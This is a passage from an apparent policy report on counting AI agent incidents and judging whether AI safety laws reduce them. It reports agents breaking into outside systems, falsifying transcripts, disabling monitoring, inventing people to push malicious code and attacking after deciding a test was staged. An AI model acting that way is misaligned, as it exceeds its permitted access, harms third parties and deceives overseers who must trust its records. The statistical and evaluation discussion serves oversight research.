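The May, June and early July events were precursors to the breach, and the breach may be a precursor to something worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. As with the helicopter route in Washington, more data would not have been enough unless someone was required to act on it.

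It is unclear how many events to count. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that coordinated the attack and about 700 took part. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so the share that joined the attack was 3.5% if that means 20,000 and 0.8% if it means 90,000. Because the 700 agents recruited and instructed each other, they are statistically much closer to one event than to 700.

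### Denominators that differ by a factor of millions

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic counted the six runs as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company's later, much wider search found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

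| Count | Rate |
|---|---|
| AISI: 10 of 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic: 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic: 4 cases in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while most of Anthropic's transcripts probably came from models that had no hacking task or no way to get online. These rates therefore do not show that Anthropic's testing was thousands of times safer than AISI's. A fairer denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the model could access the internet.

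### Delays that seem to shrink

Agents also broke into systems outside the AI industry. An OpenAI agent got past the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, though there was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). In the autumn, a security researcher's agent left its test environment and took customer records from WorkOS, a software company, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

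| Incident | First known action | Notification or disclosure | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | At least 91 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 |
| Hugging Face breach | 8 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 13 |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 4 August | 10 |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 2 November | 8 |

The table is not good evidence that notification is getting steadily faster, although it seems to show this. Anthropic found its April incident only because it went back through old runs. A company that never looked would have no long delays on record. WorkOS, the victim, noticed the unusual activity itself.

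Disclosure also looks faster for recent incidents because those that are slow to be disclosed are not public yet. Manifold Security, a company that tracks agent incidents, had listed 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, with a median of 70 days from first action to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). An incident that began on 1 September could be on that list only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. An evaluator can avoid this bias by comparing the share of incidents disclosed within, say, 30 days, and leaving out any that are too recent to judge.

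### From a break-in to a disaster

Most of these events count as precursors if we can name the further failures that separated them from disaster. AISI's most serious case was a near miss in the narrow sense. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to support its request, but a human maintainer refused. This would have become a disaster only if the maintainer had accepted the code, many users had installed it before anyone noticed, and it had done severe damage.

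The Hugging Face breach did harm, so it was a small accident that could have led to a larger one. For that to happen, the agents would also have had to reach systems that many people depend on and stay there after being discovered. The Medicare case is a weaker precursor, because a statistics portal is further from anything that could hurt people.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unwanted event that caused no loss but could have under different conditions. Nearly every software error could cause a loss if conditions were different enough, so an evaluator should require a list of the further steps that would have had to occur for the event to cause one.

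Published conditional probabilities for these events are hard to find, and it is easy to see why. Suppose that experts gave these ranges for the malicious code:

- The maintainer accepts it: 3% to 30%.
- Many users install it before anyone notices: 1% to 10%.
- It causes a disaster: 0.1% to 1%.

The product ranges from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000, a thousandfold uncertainty, because each step is uncertain by a factor of ten.

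The agent's aim is another branch of the tree, and it has no equivalent in a reactor. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The attack would probably have become a disaster only if the agents had been pursuing something that required more damage. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that independent investigators ask after each serious incident whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

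Developers can partly answer this by experiment. A developer that keeps the model and its records can restart an agent from the moment before it broke the rules and see what it does in a thousand attempts, which is impossible with an accident like Three Mile Island. Replays could estimate how likely the agent was to make each choice, but not how likely a maintainer or a security team was to stop it. They also require the developer to keep the model available to investigators. OpenAI stopped using the main model behind the breach on 25 July and moved the saved versions of that model family to restricted storage, a sensible precaution that makes outside replays harder.

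### What 122 test runs can show

We know exactly how many tests AISI ran, so we can calculate how many runs an evaluator would need to find precursor events. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations over the internet. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%.

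Suppose that a rule should halve the rate. With $p_0 = 0.082$ and $p_1 = 0.041$, the number of runs needed on each side for 80% power is

$n = \dfrac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_0(1 - p_0) + p_1(1 - p_1)]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2} \approx 535$

With only 122 runs before and 122 after, the evaluator would detect a true halving about a quarter of the time.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. Under the earlier formula for grouped events, the evaluator would need about 1,200 runs on each side if four of the ten bad runs formed one group and the other six were independent, or about 4,400 if all nine bad runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model formed one group. Deleting everything agents leave behind before starting the next run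 would cost much less than running thousands of extra tests.

The mix of models matters too:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI repeated the test with 20 runs of Mythos 5 and gave the other 23 to the five models with no such actions, we would expect about 5 bad runs in 122, half the original rate, even though no model had changed. AISI is also restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, so a repeat should produce fewer successful actions even if a law had no effect. To judge a law, the evaluator would have to keep a copy of the old test and run it on a simulated internet with no connection to the real one.

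### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the events in them may be the ones that got the most attention rather than the ones that are most probable or severe.

Their dates and units of counting can also mislead. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, is dated 1 September but combines break-ins at three organisations between April and July. A chart of entries by month would show these as one event in September.

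To avoid relying on the news, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts in which people shared records of their conversations with AI systems. They looked for signs of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. In 183,420 such records, they identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction, between October 2025 and March 2026. These figures cannot be used to calculate the rate of scheming, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words associated with it.

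Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If the number of posts measures people's readiness to report, correcting for it leaves an increase of about 2.9-fold (4.9 / 1.7). People were probably also using agents more, and the study has no count of agent-hours to correct for that. So the data are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but weak evidence that each hour of use became more dangerous.

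METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 24 of them from public documents. Twenty-one of those 24 come from reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models, and 3 come from OpenAI. As with hospitals, the company with the most incidents on the list may simply be the one that reports the most.

### Severity scales

METR grades each incident on two four-tier scales, one for how far the agent exceeded its task and one for how much it deceived people. The tiers are based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. This is similar to ranking reactor events by the number of safeguards left, and it gives evaluators a reasonable order for investigating incidents.

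The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2, because the agents acted on real systems and several warning signs pointed to the same behaviour, acquiring resources without permission. These levels can alert a government, but they cannot be used to add up risks, because nobody knows how much more likely a disaster is after a Level 3 event than after a Level 2 one. On the railway's scale for red signals, by contrast, each extra point means double the risk.

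*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* uses aviation and banking as models for near-miss reporting. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and banking rules treat near misses as data for managing risk. Both systems depend on firms reporting events in which nobody was hurt.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues come closest to a calculation in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). They use 29 tests to score a model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models carried out harmful plans undetected in simulations.

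With 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models come from one family. The simulations also combine the same 13 behaviours that the tests measure, so some correlation was to be expected. The study shows that simpler tests can help predict the results of more elaborate ones, but it gives no basis for reading a score of 0.2 as a 20% probability.

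### No accepted model of the accident

Critics of this approach can point out that nuclear engineers knew how a core melts, while nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists as open questions which sequences of events would lead to such an escape and which signs would show that a minor deviation warns of a severe one.

This is a good reason to reject any single estimate of the disaster rate, but a weaker reason to ignore precursor events, because competing models often share the same early steps. Most accounts of a loss of control include agents that evade monitoring, so a fall in undetected violations would suggest lower risk under almost all of them. An evaluator can score each event under several models and report whether the estimated risk changes in the same direction under each.

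The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. Security engineers have long experience of how intruders move from one system to another, so they could probably draw a usable event tree now.

### Systems that change within months

American reactors stay much the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model before an evaluator has collected enough incidents to estimate how often they occur. METR's catalogue contains no case of an agent effectively erasing evidence from its records. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

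Tests can partly overcome this because a laboratory can complete 535 runs much faster than a fleet of reactors can produce 46 precursors. Evaluators can also test each new model alongside its predecessor and multiply the ratios, much as statisticians link price indexes when the goods on sale change. But the errors accumulate, so after five such comparisons of equal precision, the overall ratio is about 2.2 times as uncertain, on a logarithmic scale, as a single one.

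Linking requires the old test to remain informative. If every new model scores zero, the test may have become too easy to pass, and the evaluator needs to add a harder one and run both on at least one generation of models.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a reactor valve, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of laboratory evidence on scheming.

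Suppose a model breaks the rules in 8% of runs that it treats as real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of rule-breaking is 6.6%. If a later version recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 3.8%, a drop of 42%, even though the model behaves the same in real use.

A model can also break the rules more often when it thinks it is being tested. During one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead, according to IST. The software it published ran on 15 systems belonging to outsiders. If a model breaks the rules in 8% of runs that it takes for tests and 1% of the others, the same rise in recognition raises the measured rate from 2.4% to 5.2%.

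AISI cannot yet tell to what extent its agents thought the challenge was fictional. Evaluators can ask a second model to check each transcript for signs that the agent recognised the test, then report results separately for runs with and without such signs. This works only if agents reveal that reasoning in the transcript. Evaluators could also build tests from real work that agents have already done, which would give agents fewer clues that they are being tested.

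### One fault in many places

Incidents at two nuclear plants can stem from a shared design flaw, and AI incidents are even more likely to have a common cause because thousands of copies of a model share every flaw. All four of Anthropic's cases came through one testing partner, and The Next Web had earlier reported breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. An evaluator who counted these cases as independent would greatly overestimate the statistical power of the data.

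Copying also weakens safeguards. If one monitor misses 5% of violations, two independent monitors like it together miss 0.25%, but two copies of the same monitor may still miss nearly 5%. OpenAI recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

The evaluator can count distinct faults instead of runs, and record how many agents each fault affected. Copying also makes faults easier to fix, because a developer can correct a model once and send the correction to every copy, whereas each reactor needs its own new pump.

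### Disasters without a precursor

The hardest objection to answer is that the worst disasters may come without visible warning. A person could make a biological weapon with a model's help and leave behind only an ordinary-looking conversation. A sufficiently capable agent might hide its violations until nobody could stop it, in which case the count of precursors would fall as the danger rose.

One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might also be the last. This is a judgement, not a calculated probability, but the agents in the 2026 record worked hard to falsify their own records, which gives some support to the worry about concealment.

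An evaluator can test for concealment by planting violations. If staff secretly insert 100 realistic violations into the logs and the monitors find 90, the detection rate for that kind of violation is about 90%. Repeating the test shows whether the count of precursor events fell because detection got worse. The test cannot reveal methods of hiding that the staff did not think of, so precursor counts can support claims only about paths to disaster that leave traces.

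### Standard tests and field incidents

In standard tests, evaluators know how many trials they ran and can repeat them under the same conditions. But testers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's instructions and software.

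Making a test realistic therefore makes the events rare. If AISI's 8.2% rate fell a hundredfold under ordinary conditions, detecting a halving would take about 57,000 runs in each group being compared, instead of 535. An evaluator could run the harsh test often to detect changes in the model, and the realistic test less often to check that the ratio between the two tests' event rates is stable.

Field incidents include the real users, defenders and mistakes that tests leave out, but nobody outside the companies knows how many agent-hours produced them. Some also happen where no AI developer is monitoring the agent. The WorkOS agent, for example, belonged to an outside researcher. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).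 A database built only from developers' reports could miss both incidents.

If a rule works, violations should fall both in tests and in real-world use. A fall only in tests suggests that developers trained their models to pass the tests, while a fall only in real-world use may only mean that fewer violations were reported.

### Conditions that AI already meets

Failure data is easier to collect for AI than for nuclear power. Developers have detailed records of what their agents did, often including the written reasoning behind each step, and Anthropic searched 481 million of these records. Developers can also test thousands of identical copies of a model, so they could estimate a safeguard's failure rate much faster than a reactor owner can estimate a diesel generator's. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely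 limited.

Outsiders see much less of these records. In Manifold's list, only 24% of incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. An analyst could not reconstruct most of these events the way the NRC does from a plant's report.

AI also lacks an independent body that scores every event by the same criteria. OpenAI decided which period METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while METR says the agreed period began on 26 June. Both periods exclude the events in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions and credits OpenAI with sharing over a thousand transcripts. But it acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its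 drafting and redaction decisions.

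## Attributing a change in AI indicators to a particular law

Suppose that by 2029 AI agents break into other people's computers half as often per blocked task as they did in 2026, and random checks of the logs confirm the fall. Several AI safety laws will have come into force by then. To credit one of them, an evaluator has to estimate how often agents would have broken in without it.

### What the laws require

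California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

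A company is a "large" developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

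New York's RAISE Act requires the same plans and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

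The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
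|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
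| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 | No |

California, New York and Illinois all require faster warning if people are in imminent danger, and California and Illinois set the limit at 24 hours. The New York and Illinois laws start on the same day and cover nearly the same companies, so comparing 2026 with 2027 cannot separate their effects. The Illinois audits are easier to study because they start a year later.

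Even so, these audits have a narrow purpose. The auditor describes whether the developer complied with the section on safety plans and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that the standard is substantial compliance and that the developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass an audit that one with an ambitious plan would fail.

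### Most precursor events are not reportable

California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

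The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth definition. The agents falsified some records, but lawyers could dispute whether this got them past OpenAI's monitoring and whether the test was designed to provoke it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This suggests the state did not think the current definition clearly covered such attacks.

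The official count could therefore be close to zero both before and after any improvement. An evaluator needs data on the less serious events that California does not require companies to report.

The published figures will also lack detail. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, while the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Each summary covers incidents the office has reviewed since the previous summary, so a backlog could move incidents from one year's total to the next. If the states publish only totals, nobody outside government could tell whether an incident in California's figures is also in New York's.

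The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a requirement would probably make the state's data more complete, but it would also make the number of incidents appear to rise.

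### Laws that may change before anyone can judge them

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for a stricter law. Under them, California would cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours, widen the list of reportable incidents and consider assigning auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If they adopt these changes quickly, SB 53 in its original form will have applied for only a year or two, too short a time to learn much from rare events.

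Federal law could also interrupt the record. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, even one that does not require companies to report to California. If companies switched to such a standard, California's count could fall to zero without any change in their models. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But Congress is considering a bill that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

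California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, in what Reuters calls the first state lawsuit over the AI cyberattacks. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. If a judge orders OpenAI to test its models more safely and break-ins then become rarer, an evaluator of SB 53 would have to account for the order's effect.

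The lawsuit might also make companies report less. Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies, advised by their lawyers, may conclude that volunteering such information is risky. Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many reports after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues.

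### Looking for a break in the trend

The simplest design is an interrupted time series, which the European Commission used for its aviation reporting rule. The evaluator fits a trend to the data from before the law and checks whether the rate departs from it when the law starts. For a monthly rate $y_t$, one version is

$\log y_t = a + bt + cL_t$

where $b$ is the existing trend and $L_t$ is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The law's estimated effect is to multiply the rate by $e^c$.

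Suppose the rate of unauthorised actions was already falling by 2% a month before the law. If that trend had continued without the law, the average for the following year would have been about 22% below the average for the year before. If it was actually 35% below, the rate was 0.65 / 0.78, or about 0.83, of what the trend predicted, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of about 17%.

Attributing a change in an indicator to a law is correct only if the old trend would have continued without the law. That is hard to believe for AI, because developers release new models every few months, and one new model could shift the indicator more than any law.

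Companies also prepare for a law before it applies. California enacted SB 53 three months before it took effect, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in early July 2026, almost 18 months before the first audits. Suppose a company cuts its rate from 10 violations per 1,000 blocked tasks to 6 while it prepares, and stays there. A test for a change in the rate on the law's start date would find no effect, although the law caused the whole fall. The evaluator can leave out the months of preparation and compare 10 with 6, but a longer gap between the two measurements leaves more time for something else to cause the change.

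AI companies also made voluntary changes in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. According to Reuters, it published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September and promised to err on the side of transparency. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. These changes came after New York and Illinois had passed their laws but before either law applied. If we leave out those months, when companies were preparing for the laws, we lose the best data for separating the laws' effects from those of the voluntary changes.

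The two states acted before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the attack did not prompt their laws. This avoids one problem with the nuclear rules, where the accident that prompted them was also the main reason the early record looked so bad. But 2026 may still have been an unusually bad year, in which case 2027 would probably look better even without the new laws. This problem is worse for California's proposed amendments, which the attacks prompted.

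Companies may also have done what a law requires long before it existed. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made safety plans an industry practice. Since those companies were already publishing plans, the law's benefit would have to come from better plans or closer compliance.

### Comparing with companies outside the law

A difference-in-differences design uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the law. With $T$ for the covered group, $C$ for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the estimated ratio is

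$\dfrac{y_{T1} / y_{T0}}{y_{C1} / y_{C0}}$

If violations fall by 40% at companies the law covers and by 20% at other companies, the covered companies have 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, times the violations expected without the law, so the law cut their violations by 25%. The two groups may start from different rates, but this estimate assumes that without the law, both rates would have changed by the same percentage.

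Catherine Hausman used this design on American reactors in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. Hausman compared the sold reactors with the unsold ones, before and after the sales. Her measures included initiating events, fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious enforcement actions by the NRC. She found little evidence that safety had worsened, and some measures improved.

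The sold reactors also ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% increase in operating performance. So even if the number of initiating events per year had stayed the same, the rate per hour of operation would have fallen slightly.

The design suited these reactors well. The sales depended largely on state electricity policy, so the sold reactors were not simply the ones with the worst safety records. The NRC applied the same safety rules and collected the same data at sold and unsold reactors. A sale in Illinois did little to change how a utility in Georgia ran its plant, although owners could learn from each other.

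AI developers differ on each point. The state laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Companies that stay out of the American market differ from the others in many ways besides not being covered by these laws.

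Comparing places does not help either. If a developer makes its model safer to comply with a California law and releases the same model everywhere, users in Texas benefit as much as users in California. A comparison of incidents in the two states would show no effect, however well the law worked.

Spillover between companies also makes a law's effect look smaller. Suppose that a law cuts violations by 40% at covered companies, and that uncovered companies cut theirs by 20% by copying some of the new safeguards. An evaluator who compares the two groups would estimate that the law cut violations by only 25% (0.6/0.8 = 0.75), and would miss the benefit at the uncovered companies.

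Comparing kinds of failure within the same company is more promising. The study of automatic train braking compared accidents that the brakes could prevent with those they could not. For AI, an evaluator could compare unauthorised access to other companies' systems, which a new safety plan should reduce, with ordinary mistakes such as deleting the wrong file in a permitted folder. If both fall by half, the new model probably just fails less often in general. If only unauthorised access falls, the safety plan is a better explanation, though the comparison cannot show whether the company adopted it because of the law.

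### Laws with different start dates

When a law starts to apply to different companies at different times, the companies it doesn't yet cover can serve as a comparison group. AI laws take effect in stages, from August 2025 in Europe to January 2028 for the Illinois audits, but most stages add new duties for the same companies, so at any given time there are almost no uncovered companies to compare them with.

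Some companies will come under these laws later than others, once they have grown enough. A developer becomes "large" in California after a year with more than $500 million in revenue, and Illinois requires a developer's first audit 90 days after it qualifies, if that is later than 1 January 2028. An evaluator could compare a newly covered developer with one that is still below the threshold, but a company whose revenue is growing quickly is probably also hiring security staff and gaining users, both of which affect the number of incidents.

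Companies that are already covered make a poor comparison group if the law's effect grows over time. Suppose that neither of these companies would have changed without the law:

| Violations a year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, covered from year 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Company B, covered from year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

From year 2 to year 3, violations fall by 10 at B and by 20 at A. An evaluator who used A as the comparison would conclude that the law had added 10 violations at B, although it reduced violations at both companies. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that standard regressions include such comparisons. The evaluator should compare A with B only in year 2, when B is not yet covered.

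### Just above and just below a threshold

A regression discontinuity design compares companies or models on either side of a legal threshold. A company with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, but California imposes its full set of duties only on the first. If the first has clearly fewer incidents per agent-hour, the law is a plausible explanation.

Comparing developers above and below the revenue threshold would measure the combined effect of the safety plan, the summaries of internal risks and the threat of a penalty, which apply only above it. The comparison would not measure the effect of the duty to report incidents, because that duty applies to frontier developers of any size. Incidents might even appear to rise at the threshold if companies report more once they can be fined for not reporting.

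The main difficulty is that there may be no frontier developers with revenue near $500 million. To find enough companies, the evaluator would have to include some with revenue of $100 million or $5 billion, and companies that far apart in size differ in more than their legal duties. A result at the threshold would also be weak evidence about the largest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous.

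There are more models than companies, so the training threshold is somewhat more useful. But a developer can choose to stop training just short of it. Suppose 15 models fall within 10% of the threshold, 12 below and 3 above. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 12 below would be about 2%. The evaluator should then suspect that developers are avoiding the law, and that the models on the two sides are not comparable.

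Developers could also apply the same safeguards to all their models, which is good for safety but leaves no difference to measure between models above and below the threshold. The threshold itself may change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

### Inspecting workplaces at random

Random selection solves many of these problems because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. California's workplace safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury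 costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. This was sensible because an inspection can lead an employer to record injuries more completely, which could hide a real fall in injuries. For AI, the equivalent of a compensation claim might be a complaint from a company whose systems an AI agent entered.

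The study measured the effect of an inspection, not of California's safety law, because the law covered both groups. Similarly, randomised AI audits could show whether an audit makes a company safer, but not what the company would have done if Illinois had never passed SB 315.

### What six companies can show

Levine and his co-authors had 818 workplaces, but an AI law may cover only a handful of companies. Suppose that there are six developers and a law covers three of them. If the law has no effect and officials chose the three at random, we can calculate how often chance would produce a result as good as the one we see. There are

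$\binom{6}{3} = \dfrac{6 \times 5 \times 4}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 20$

ways to choose three companies out of six.

Suppose violations fall by 60%, 50% and 40% at the three companies the law covers. At three other companies, they fall by 30%, fall by 10% and rise by 5%. Of the 20 possible sets of three companies, the covered set has the largest average fall, so the one-sided p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is the smallest p-value possible with six companies, three of them covered. In a two-sided test, which also allows for the law doing harm, the smallest is 0.10.

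A single company can weaken even that result. If the fall at the uncovered company had been 45% instead of 30%, another group of three companies would have a larger average fall than the three covered ones, and the p-value would double to 0.10.

| Companies | Covered by the law | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
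| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A million more transcripts from each company would make that company's rate more precise, but would not change this table. The third row is closest to the real situation, in which the laws cover every major developer and a test of this kind can show nothing. Even the first row overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if the regulated companies were chosen at random. Legislators choose the companies with the most revenue and computing power, which are probably on different trends from the rest.

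Randomising the order of audits gives a better test. If officials audit six companies in random order, there are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.001. At each stage, the evaluator compares the companies already audited with those still waiting. The effect would have to appear quickly and be large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. The waiting companies would also have to keep their practices unchanged, and they probably wouldn't if they could read the first audit reports. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft.

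### Keeping logs and old models

An evaluator who wants to judge the Illinois audits should have a baseline before the audits begin in 2028. The most urgent step is to ask developers to keep their agents' logs, because if a company deletes its 2026 logs in 2027, nobody could rebuild the baseline. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep logs.

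An evaluator who has the logs can run the same version of the detection software on every year's transcripts. Developers would not have to search all of them. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains a serious violation before the law, a random sample of 460,000 from each period would give a baseline of about 46 violations, enough to detect a halving if violations are independent. The two samples should have the same mix of tasks, or the evaluator should weight them to match.

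Archived models make it possible to separate a change in the model from a change in its safeguards. The evaluator runs the old and new models on the same tasks, each with the old and the new safeguards. Here is an invented result:

| Share of runs with a violation | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 4% |
| New model | 12% | 6% |

The new safeguards cut the rate by half for both models, but the new model is 50% more likely to break the rules than the old one with the same safeguards, so outside observers would see the rate fall by only a quarter, from 8% to 6%. If a law led the company to adopt the new safeguards, it reduced the rate by twice the proportion that the outside figures suggest. The tests could also show the opposite, that better models caused the whole improvement and the safeguards required by law did nothing.

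This requires developers to archive the monitoring software, instructions and tools as well as the model, and to run the tests on a simulated internet.

### Registering the analysis

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should publish the main indicator, the dates to compare, the months to leave out and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily find an indicator that improved by chance. The registered plan should also cover how to handle likely disruptions, such as a federal law that replaces the state ones or a developer that stops offering its models in Illinois.

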